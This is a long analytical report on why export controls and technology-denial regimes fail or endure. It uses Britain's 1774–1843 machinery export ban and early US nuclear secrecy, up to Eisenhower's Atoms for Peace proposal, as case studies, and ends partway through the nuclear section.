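# When the Spread of Technology Defeats Access Denial, and What Replaces It

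## What access denial is and how technology gets past it

An access-denial regime is a set of laws and agreements meant to keep a technology, its parts or the knowledge behind it from certain states. Governments have tried this for about 250 years. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the late eighteenth century. The United States made the design of atomic bombs secret by law in 1946, and since 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The usual tools are secrecy rules, export licences and pressure on the few firms that make some essential part. In this report, "the leader" means the state ahead in the technology, and "the follower" means the state trying to obtain or match it.

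Most technologies that leaders try to deny are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. A leader that refuses to sell them also gives up civilian trade, and often annoys friendly countries that wanted to buy or sell them. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1958 that export controls must weaken the rival's military enough to justify the losses to the country imposing them, including any loss of its own military strength.

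### Four approaches

Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland study of American policy since 1945, sorted the ways of controlling a dangerous technology into four:

- Unilateral access denial: one country tries to keep the technology from everybody else by its own efforts. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed off bomb-making information even to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb.
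- Allies versus adversaries: a bloc shares technology internally and withholds it from the opposing bloc. After the Second World War the United States rebuilt Western Europe while pressing the same countries to keep sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc.
- Suppliers against seekers: the states that can make the technology agree on what none of them will sell, whatever their other quarrels. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974, had both Washington and Moscow as members.
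- Cooperative management: suppliers and recipients agree on rules for use and on ways to check them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection, in return for help with peaceful nuclear programmes.

An alliance excludes states by political loyalty, while a suppliers' group excludes any state that lacks the technology and might misuse it, so the group's members may have to refuse their own allies. Unlike all the denial approaches, cooperative management leaves access open and regulates use. It relies on conditional cooperation, in which states get access in return for accepting limits on use and a way to check them. Inspection by another state or an international body means that compliance doesn't rest on a promise alone.

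Gallagher and her co-authors call denial "a stopgap solution at best". In their account, it slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, while cooperative management of nuclear technology was weaker than some people wanted but more durable. But both superpowers feared the spread of nuclear weapons, including to their own allies, and no such shared fear existed for computers or machine tools. That fear may explain the stability of nuclear cooperation as much as the cooperative approach does.

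### What gives a regime its grip

A leader can deny others a technology only if they cannot get it elsewhere. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) give two conditions for export controls to work. The state or group imposing the control needs a large enough share of the market that its refusal to sell changes what a buyer can obtain. The goods should also be of a kind that officials can stop, meaning tangible, large and shipped through few ports. Algorithms and software do not meet the second condition.

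The market condition is easiest to meet at a chokepoint, a step in production that few suppliers can perform and that others cannot soon replace. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave the idea its current form by describing a "chokepoint effect", in which a state that has power over the central points of a global network can shut its adversaries out. Its test cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system for banks, but analysts now apply the idea mostly to supply chains.

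One country seldom controls the whole supply of a technology, so denial also depends on cooperation. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* uses a grid to classify controls by how tightly supply is held and how widely countries cooperate. Nuclear controls had both tight supply and wide cooperation. In the 1990s, the United States controlled the supply of supercomputers but had few partners in restricting India's access to them. Controls on biotechnology had wide cooperation, but production was scattered across the world. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption had neither tight supply nor wide cooperation. The grid is useful but cannot predict much by itself. India faced the strongest type of regime in nuclear technology and still mastered the whole fuel cycle after decades of work, and Goswami reads the American–Indian nuclear agreement of 2008 as an admission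 of defeat. He therefore adds a second grid, which classifies the follower country by its own research strength and its access to other partners.

Specialists use the term "foreign availability" when a follower can get an equivalent product from a source that the leader does not control. *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, part of the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, sets four criteria for it. The item must be available in fact, come from a non-American source, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. The last criterion matters most. For a country under controls, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add nothing significant to its military potential. A few smuggled machines would not be enough. Production inside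 the follower's own borders counts, so an item can meet the test without any foreign seller once the follower learns to make it. If the Secretary of Commerce finds foreign availability, the national-security control no longer applies unless the President overrides the finding, in which case the President must negotiate with the governments of the source countries to close the gap.

### The routes through

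The most contested route is independent development, in which the follower works the technology out itself. R. Scott Kemp argued, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported, that governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely too heavily on restricting supply because they wrongly assume that all but a few advanced industrial countries depend on foreign technology. Carnegie (2010), a think tank, introduced a discussion with the scholars Matthew Kroenig and David Albright from nearly the opposite premise, that would-be nuclear powers rarely generate programmes on their own and are helped by other states, firms and illicit networks. The two claims are more compatible than they seem. Governments in a hurry look for help, so the fact that most programmes received it does not show that they would have failed without it. Supply-side controls depend on that being true.

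A buyer can purchase from another supplier without breaking any law if that supplier is outside the regime. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) studied Russia, China and North Korea as "secondary" suppliers of missiles and other weapons technology, and judged that the traditional controls sometimes slowed this trade or raised its price but left it largely untouched. North Korea is a difficult case for access denial because it was impoverished, yet it learned to build increasingly capable missiles and then exported them.

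Diversion starts with a lawful sale and moves the item to a forbidden user or use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test with a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. More often, the item reaches a forbidden user through a chain of resellers or a shell company that exists only on paper. American officials quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of Cold War and present-day controls, estimate that a buyer can set up a shell company in days, while uncovering what it does may take years.

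States use espionage to get technology that nobody will sell them. The Soviet KGB created a special directorate in 1963 to acquire Western equipment and technology. Spies are much better at getting documents and sample machines than at getting the skill used to make them.

Skill travels with people, so recruiting a rival's engineers can be worth more than stealing their drawings. Leaders are also tempted to restrict the movement of skilled people for this reason. Leung and her co-authors warned in 2019 that this could backfire because more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States were foreign nationals, the largest group from China, and driving them out would give competitors their skills.

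Finally, a follower can switch to a technique that doesn't need the denied item. When China limited exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) to Japan in 2010, Japan developed recycling methods and alternative materials and, by Goswami's account, cut its dependence within five years.

These routes differ in how much control they leave the leader. A follower that relies on smuggled parts has to keep smuggling them, so the leader can keep trying to disrupt the supply. The leader permanently loses that control once the follower has built its own version or found a way to do without it. Gallagher and colleagues found that denial often spurred this kind of development. Tighter controls on smuggling may therefore push a follower to develop alternatives that the leader cannot disrupt.

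### Why access is not yet capability

Acquiring a technology is only the beginning of its spread. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* divides the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access | Export controls, monitoring, sabotage, computer security, regulation |
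| Adoption | They put the technology into production or widespread use | Tacit knowledge, complexity, unsuitable organisations, low absorption capacity |
| Integration | They alter existing systems to make room for it | Complexity of the whole system, poor governance, lack of home manufacture, weak motivation |
| Stabilization | Other states act to contain or reverse the effects | Norms, confidence-building, arms control, ways to tell civilian from military programmes |

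Export controls fall mainly in the first row. The obstacles in the two middle rows are internal to the follower rather than imposed by the leader.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The usual example is riding a bicycle, and Montgomery gives the example of designing a nuclear weapon. A blueprint gives the dimensions of a part but may not include the designer's reasons for choosing that tolerance or alloy, and an engineer who doesn't know those reasons cannot tell which changes are harmless. Absorption capacity is a state's ability to use an acquired technology and build on it. It requires money, equipment, mature organisations and some freedom to experiment.

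Merton gives a good example of low absorption capacity. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and no export control stood in the way of their use. Years later, in 1975, a survey found many of them unused, and 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

Pakistan's uranium programme shows how a lack of tacit knowledge can slow a country even when it has stolen a design. The centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan took from the European consortium Urenco were incomplete and inaccurate, described a model Urenco had already abandoned, and didn't explain the designers' reasons. Kemp, cited by Montgomery, estimates that the eventual Pakistani design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simpler type themselves. Pakistan was attempting a harder machine from a thin industrial base, so the comparison is imperfect,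 but it suggests that stealing a design doesn't always save time.

### What counts as defeat

Goswami lists permanent denial, delay, and pressure to negotiate as reasons leaders impose controls, and argues that the controls' effectiveness can be judged only against their objective. On this view, controls are defeated when they no longer keep the follower from the capability for long enough to serve the leader's stated aim.

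Suppose a follower would have needed N years to reach some capability without controls, and takes C years with them. The controls delayed it by C − N years. If N is six and C is eleven, the delay was five years. The follower now has the technology, but the controls still succeeded if the leader wanted only a five-year delay, perhaps to field the next generation of its own equipment, and failed only if it wanted to keep the follower out forever.

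So the same historical record can support two verdicts, depending on what the controls were for. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reaches two verdicts on CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. If the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer, the embargo clearly failed. If it was to preserve a Western lead in advanced military technology, the answer is less clear, and the controls plausibly helped. When a government imposes a control for leverage, the control succeeds when the government trades it away. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such a trade in June 2025, when the United States agreed to lift new controls and allow licensed sales of one Nvidia AI chip, while China agreed to license exports of rare earths. CSIS thinks neither side should have been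 using export controls this way, but lifting controls as part of a deal is clearly not a leak.

Access denial can have four outcomes. It may hold, as it has for North Korea, whose chip production Goswami puts decades behind the frontier. It may only delay the follower, as it did with India's nuclear fuel cycle. It may collapse, as the encryption controls did, when the follower can get the technology so easily that the rules burden only the leader's own firms. Or the leader may convert it into conditional cooperation, as the United States began to do with civilian nuclear technology in 1954. The follower gets access under both collapse and conversion, but in conversion the leader still has something worth offering when it changes course, so it can ask for limits and inspection in return.

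### Why durability is hard to judge

Historians can observe only C in the arithmetic above. They have to guess N, the time the follower would have needed without controls, so every claim about what a regime achieved depends on that guess.

The Soviet case shows how widely guesses about the effect of export controls vary. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. The agency would say only that export controls were "possibly" responsible for some of the gap, and it put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found that most observers agreed that Western technology had helped the Soviet military but not on how much. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, calls the controls successful but adds that the Soviet and Chinese economies had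 largely isolated themselves from the West by choice. This is a large concession, because an economy that shuts itself off would have lagged anyway. Merton's best indirect evidence that the controls hurt is that Moscow lobbied hard against them. The lobbying shows that Soviet officials thought the controls harmed them, but not how much harm the controls did.

The best-known cases are also a poor sample. A smuggling scandal or a surprise weapons test draws attention to a control that failed, whereas a state that looked at the obstacles and never started leaves little for historians to find, so the record overstates how often controls fail. Other cases can make controls look more effective than they were. Montgomery notes that Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently because they lacked a clear motive. Counting them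 as successes for export controls would credit the controls with decisions these states made largely for their own reasons.

Researchers also don't choose their cases at random. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their five emerging technologies partly because officials already wanted to control them or because the technologies were young enough for chokepoints to exist. This explains why none of the five fell in the part of their chart for technologies that are neither feasible nor desirable to control. Governments also affect the selection, because they deny the technologies they think matter most. Capable followers tend to spend the most to get those same technologies, so the average historical case involves an unusually determined opponent. A failure rate taken from such cases would be too pessimistic for a minor component that nobody is desperate to have.

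## Britain's ban on exporting machinery, 1774–1843

In the late eighteenth century Britain had the most advanced textile machinery in the world, and Parliament tried by law to keep it from other countries. An act of 1696 had already forbidden the export of knitting frames, but in the early eighteenth century the chief worry was the loss of skilled workers. Around 1700 most industrial technique existed only as the skill of workmen, so a foreign government that wanted an English process had to hire someone who practised it. An act of 1719 made it a crime to entice a skilled worker abroad to practise or teach his trade. (Some lists give 1718, the year in which that session of Parliament opened.)

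Over the next seventy years Parliament added many more tools and machines to the ban, and finally drawings. Adam Smith described the earlier acts in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, and the government printed summaries in its official newspaper, The Gazette. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a history of the ban based on Board of Trade records, lists the statutes on textiles and metals.

| Act | What it forbade | Penalty |
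|---|---|---|
| 1696 | Exporting knitting frames | Loss of the frame and £40 |
| 1719 | Enticing artisans abroad | Up to £100 and three months in prison; a year in prison for a repeat offence |
| 1750 | The same; also exporting tools for wool and silk | £500 per artisan and a year in prison, then £1,000 and two years; £200 for tools |
| 1774 | Exporting tools for cotton, linen, wool and silk | £200 for the exporter and £200 for a ship's master who knew |
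| 1781–1786 | Exporting textile machines, their parts, models and plans; iron- and steel-working equipment; equipment for paper, glass, pottery and leather | Similar to the earlier acts |

After the 1780s it was illegal to export either a spinning machine or a drawing of one. A British ambassador or consul could also order an artisan who was already abroad to return home. If he did not return within six months, he lost his property in Britain, his right to inherit there and his status as a subject. Adam Smith, writing in 1783, complained that master manufacturers wanted "the monopoly of the ingenuity of all their countrymen" and had sacrificed the liberty of workers to get it.

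### How the skill left

France had been recruiting workmen in England for decades by then. John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government from the middle of the century. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he obtained samples of products and tools and persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. Workmen kept leaving under the stricter laws, and in December 1810 The Gazette reprinted the penalties because artisans had gone abroad "from Time to Time" in spite of them.

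Samuel Slater was the most famous of these emigrants. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning frame made the cotton factory possible. Slater sailed for New York in 1789, carrying no drawings or models for customs officers to find. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought American-built copies of Arkwright's frame, but they did not work well enough to use. Brown had the money and roughly the design, but he lacked the tacit knowledge needed to make the machines work. Slater built new frames from memory, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power at Pawtucket.

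Arkwright patented his frame in 1769, so the American lag was about 21 years. The export laws don't account for all of that delay. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, finds that market forces and technical constraints, as well as efforts to encourage or block the transfer, helped determine when Americans adopted each British technique.

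British mechanics founded firms on the Continent. William Cockerill of Lancashire began building textile machinery at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, around 1799, and in 1817 his son John opened the works at Seraing, which became one of Europe's great machine-makers. Many countries wanted such men for the same reason Brown had needed Slater, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*.

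A parliamentary committee examined these issues in 1824. Its resolutions, printed in full in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, give no number of emigrants and refer only to "many able and intelligent artisans". The committee judged that no existing or new law was likely to stop a worker who was determined to leave. It also found that many British artisans abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they wrongly believed they would be punished for having left. In their case, the ban was keeping British skills abroad.

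### How the machines left

Machines were easier to search for than skills, but the customs service was badly placed to do it. William Gladstone, who introduced the 1843 repeal bill as President of the Board of Trade (the department for commerce), explained in a speech recorded in Hansard that smuggled brandy could still be seized after it passed the port, whereas a machine that got past the port had left the country. Britain also had no general system of export duties, so nobody routinely opened outgoing parcels.

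Exporters evaded the ban by taking machines apart and sending the pieces separately. Customs officers had to sell seized tools at public auction, but a few parts of a spinning machine were worthless to anyone without the rest. According to Gladstone, the original owners usually bought them back for a nominal sum and then exported them. Other exporters mislabelled their goods. One man boasted of shipping 500 spiral cutters, used to shear the surface of woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters" for farms.

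By the 1840s, the rates for smuggling machinery out of Britain had been published. In a Commons debate in February 1841, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of machinery*, the Manchester member Mark Philips read out figures from the machine-makers' own pamphlet. According to these figures, smugglers charged 40 to 50 percent of the value for bulky machinery, 10 to 25 percent for small machinery, and an average of 25 percent for a whole cotton mill. The machine-makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had a motive to make smuggling sound easy. But another member described a company at Cambrai in France that would deliver any English machine for the same 25 percent, and customs officials had called the law unworkable since 1824. James Emerson Tennent, a member from Belfast, put the charge at 50 to 75 percent, though he too thought the law had failed.

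The total volume of smuggled machinery can only be guessed. Joseph Brotherton, another supporter of repeal, told the Commons in 1843 that £500,000 worth of machinery had gone out through customs in the past year and that smugglers had probably taken twice as much. He gave no basis for the second figure. Customs kept a register of seizures from 1825, which Jeremy used, but it leaves out the machinery that was smuggled out successfully.

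### Licences and the mistake about tools

Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 but postponed a decision on machinery. Many manufacturers wanted to keep the machinery ban. Nottingham petitioned against repeal in 1825, and cotton manufacturers feared that foreign orders would raise the price of machines when new mills already stood empty for lack of them. Manufacturers also expected the Continent to follow the example of Scottish cotton-spinners, who had at first bought all their machines from Lancashire but soon learned to copy them and stopped buying.

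In 1825 a second committee thought machinery should eventually be as free to export as any other goods. In the meantime it recommended that the Privy Council go on allowing exports case by case, though in practice the Board of Trade handled the licences. William Huskisson, then the Board's president, said in 1826 that his rule was to allow the export of bulky machines containing a lot of raw material and to hold back recent inventions whose value lay in clever mechanism. A customs act of 1833 listed the tools and utensils that remained prohibited.

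Tennent showed in 1841 that licensing officers knew little about machinery and judged it largely by weight, so an ingenious machine could leave if it was heavy enough. Most "tools" could be exported freely, and by then the word covered planing machines up to thirty feet long and lathes that could finish an iron beam in hours. A foreign workshop could use them to build the machines that Britain refused to sell. One such "tool" made the brushes for combing cotton from wire and leather, and a boy could mind two or three at once. A machine-maker had told Philips that the tools exported each year would nearly have equipped eight or ten of the largest machine works in Britain.

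The officials had misjudged where the technical knowledge was held. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's article, describes how that knowledge shifted from individual artisans to small specialised teams, and then into machine tools. British policy did not keep up with this shift, and the government allowed the export of heavy tools just as they became the most useful thing a foreign machine-maker could buy.

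Legal exports under the licences rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, according to official figures, and sales to Europe grew thirteenfold. The licences also helped smugglers. An exporter could send the permitted quantity in instalments and in pieces, and customs officers could hardly tell whether the pieces belonged to the machine on the licence. When the Board refused one applicant, he replied that it made no difference to him, since the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

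### The argument in 1841 and 1843

The machine-makers complained mainly that the ban had created their competitors. Gladstone said that hardly any machinery had been made abroad in 1825. By 1841 Philips could list large works in France, Belgium, Switzerland, Saxony, Prussia and Russia. Belgian machine exports averaged £146,000 a year in the five years before repeal. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had placed his orders in Belgium because of the British law. The Radical MP Joseph Hume knew of a £100,000 order that had gone abroad because the maker could not be sure of getting a licence in time.

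The Board had relaxed the rules for cotton machinery but not for flax, which provided something close to a test of this claim. Machine-makers from Lancashire and Leeds reported that Zurich had given up building cotton machines once British ones were available, while its flax-spinners were still ready to order from France and Belgium. These machine-makers stood to gain from repeal, but Belgian machine-makers, who stood to lose from it, also told their own minister that British machines were displacing theirs wherever Britain had relaxed the ban. The ban had therefore been protecting foreign makers from their cheapest competitor. Lifting it could win back some of the customers, but it could not restore Britain's power to decide whether foreigners had machines at all.

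Gladstone also tried to calculate how much the ban still helped British textile firms. A foreign-built machine cost 20 to 30 percent more than a British one of equal quality, but freight and import duties would offset most of that difference, so repeal would save a foreign mill-owner only 5 to 10 percent on his machines. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery accounted for no more than 5 percent of the value of the cloth. By these figures, the ban put a foreign manufacturer at a disadvantage of only 5 to 10 percent of that 5 percent, or between a quarter and a half of one percent of the value of his cloth.

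Charles Hindley, who represented the spinning town of Ashton, disagreed with this calculation. He argued that a mill with £60,000 of machinery paid out about that much again in wages and profits, so Britain would be giving up continuing employment for a single sale. He also thought smuggling could be stopped, because machine-makers could be made to register everything they built and a whole district knew when a works was building for export. The register was a serious proposal, and Gladstone had no direct answer to it. The argument about employment is weaker, because it assumes that the foreign mill would not exist without British machines. According to Tennent, the Belgians had built a new flax mill at Ghent even though it cost £8 a spindle, compared with £4 10s. to £5 for a better one in Belfast.

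### How long the ban held

The ban on exporting machinery remained law for 69 years after the act of 1774, and the ban on enticing artisans lasted 105 years. Neither was effective for nearly that long. If the aim was to keep machine spinning a British monopoly, Slater had broken it within sixteen years of the 1774 act. The bans kept foreigners from building modern machinery in quantity for longer, perhaps until the late 1820s. By 1840 Tennent had seen rooms at a technical institute in Berlin with originals or models of every complex spinning machine used in England, and his hosts assured him that they received improvements at once.

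Even the Continent's slower progress is hard to attribute to the ban. War repeatedly cut the Continent off from British trade between 1793 and 1815. A committee report quoted by the mathematician Charles Babbage in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* attributed weak foreign competition to a lack of capital, of enterprise among the masters and of other advantages that Britain had. On that view, Continental firms would have lagged even without the ban. Foreign production, started by emigrant mechanics and later equipped with legally exported British tools, finally defeated the ban.

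### Repeal without conditions

The 1841 committee backed total and unconditional repeal by six votes to five. The close vote was about how much to leave to the government. When one member moved against immediate repeal, only he voted for the motion. The Commons gave Gladstone's bill its second reading on 10 August 1843 by 96 to 18. Ministers then moved it into a general customs bill. According to Hansard, the Lords passed that bill on 21 August despite a written protest from Earl Stanhope, who argued that Britain was giving away an advantage it ought to keep.

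The Board of Trade decided which types of machine could be exported, and its licences never governed how buyers used them. Inspectors abroad would have had little to look for, because Parliament did not distinguish between good and bad uses of a spinning frame. It feared that foreigners would use the frame for its intended purpose, spinning cotton.

The only form of conditional access proposed was commercial. In 1841 some people suggested that Britain export machinery only to countries that granted it trade advantages by treaty. The Spectator, a weekly that strongly favoured repeal, reported that a Belfast manufacturer named Herdman, who opposed repeal, conceded to the committee that any country admitted to the trade could supply all the others, so Britain would have to ban exports to everyone or allow them to everyone. Parliament chose to lift the ban for all countries. Gladstone refused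 even to replace it with an export duty, for fear of losing the trade, and Britain asked no foreign government for anything in return.

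## From nuclear monopoly to inspected sharing, 1943–1972

The United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself for about ten years, and then began supplying it to countries that promised to use it peacefully and let inspectors check. Britain had set no conditions when it stopped denying other countries its machinery.

An atomic bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share to a level that works in a bomb. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and chemists extract it from the used fuel by reprocessing. Most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, and all of them make some plutonium, so a state that shares civilian nuclear technology also shares part of what a bomb requires.

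### Secrecy, ore and the McMahon Act

At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would tell anyone else about the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged them to inform the Soviet Union and negotiate controls before an arms race began. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr knew that the Soviets had been aware of the project since 1942. The two leaders rejected his idea in September 1944. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and promised Britain full collaboration after the war in military and commercial uses of atomic energy. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers, according to a history of the project by OSTI, the American Energy Department's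 information office.

The two governments also tried to buy up the world's uranium ore, above all from the Belgian Congo, through a joint body called the Combined Development Trust. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chaired it. In December 1945 Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium then being produced. That figure covered only existing production, and the Soviet Union had hardly begun to look for ore. According to Groves, the large low-grade deposits that miners could soon develop were in South Africa and Sweden, and Sweden was outside the Trust.

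Officials disagreed about the purpose of these efforts. Groves wrote in April 1945 that America's future would be much safer if it kept its lead (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). Two days later, Stimson told Truman it was "practically certain" that the country could not stay in this position indefinitely, because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

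Congress sided with Groves. It debated atomic legislation in early 1946, as news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. That August, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material, meaning material that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It also created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which covered how to make bombs, how to produce fissionable material and how to use that material for power. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act barred any exchange of information with other nations, even on industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

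The Act ended Britain and Canada's access along with everyone else's. Most members of Congress had never heard of the promise to Churchill, and McMahon told him in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if they had known of it. The Soviet Union had less to lose because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.

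### Four years or twenty

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the war, and James Conant, his colleague and the president of Harvard, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They thought that nobody could monopolise the raw materials. They proposed that the government publish the science, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and seek inspection by an international body (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

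Groves usually estimated that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Stimson's September 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* gave a minimum of four years and a maximum of twenty. Stimson thought the difference mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be "willing and cooperative partners" when they got the bomb.

Groves had a reason for his confidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a hearing at which executives of the companies that had built the bomb plants gave their own estimates of how long the Soviets would need. Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated that they would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through more than five million delicate barriers. Developing the barrier alone would take five of those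 years. Rafferty knew diffusion plants well, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium from a reactor, so the Soviets could test it without solving the problem he described.

Other forecasts varied widely, and only the Air Force got it right. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, lists 1952 as a common guess among scientists, 1954 from an engineer in Look magazine, the mid- to late 1950s from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and 1970 from a few pessimists about Soviet science.

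The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the start of the American monopoly to the first American test, on 16 July 1945. By that count, the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Bush and Conant's forecast, counted from the date of their memorandum, was about a year too short, and Groves's was about sixteen years too long.

The Soviets built their own industry, with help from espionage. Their first bomb closely copied the American design that Fuchs had described, and historians commonly guess that the spies saved them a year or two. Washington also helped by publishing an official account of the bomb project in August 1945, which revealed which production methods had worked. The Soviets clearly had enough uranium, too. According to Marginal Revolution, they could use German uranium and had 40 percent of the world's known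 reserves on their own territory, though that share is hard to reconcile with Groves's survey. Groves had also doubted Soviet engineers, but they did very well with what they had.

Britain provides a cleaner test of the McMahon Act, because its scientists had worked inside the project before Congress shut them out. The government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led a team that relied partly on what its members remembered, as Samuel Slater had relied on his memory of Derbyshire. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, six years after the Act. The Act probably delayed Britain and certainly cost it money, since Britain had to build reactors and a reprocessing plant with little American help. Washington needed British consent to get the ore it wanted, and in 1948 it offered some technical information in exchange for most of Britain's share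 of the Congo supply. Congress allowed the exchange of weapons information with Britain again in 1958, after the British had shown that they could do without it.

### Why international control failed in 1946

While it still had a nuclear monopoly, the American government considered giving it up. Bush drew up a plan for the Secretary of State in November 1945. According to OSTI, countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information and set up inspection, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The Secretary also wanted to know what to do with the bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves assumed that the United States would keep producing at least the explosive material.

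A more ambitious plan followed in March 1946. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, chaired the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of the plan. They thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because the same mines, reactors and factories would serve both power and bombs. An inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with a legal plant. Groves accepted the burden of inspection. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee the world needed "inspectors who can go everywhere", including into every man's house.

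The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own all uranium and run every activity with a military application. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so nobody would need to prove intent. Nations could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or made useless for bombs. This isn't possible, though the consultants believed it was. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no state could seize them all if the system broke down.

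Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, changed it in ways that favoured the United States. His version left mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and the great powers would lose their veto in atomic matters. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States had to reveal or surrender anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could obtain the survey results and then withdraw without losing much.

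Andrei Gromyko's Soviet counter-plan reversed the Baruch Plan's order by putting disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In December 1946 the Baruch Plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were widely understood as a Soviet veto.

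Each side was asking the other to take the irreversible step first. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have exposed their resources and stopped their programme while trusting a rival to disarm later. The Americans could keep their bombs until the last stage, and would still know how to make them afterwards. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviets weren't building some. Better drafting might have narrowed the gap, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks would have failed anyway, because by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. Stalin's bomb programme was also well under way, and a country that expects to have a technology in a few years has little reason to concede much for a share in it.

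### Eisenhower's argument from spread to sharing

By the end of 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested atomic bombs, and both superpowers were developing hydrogen weapons. On 8 December, Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the Western monopoly had ended years before. He said the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others", and that having far more weapons could not prevent the damage of a surprise attack. Since secrecy could no longer contain the knowledge, he proposed using American nuclear help to influence how other countries used it. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity.

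Eisenhower presented the plan's modest scale as an advantage. Governments could start with small contributions without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system, the issue that had stalled the Baruch Plan. The contributions would also reduce the stocks available for bombs. Two days after the speech, he noted in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

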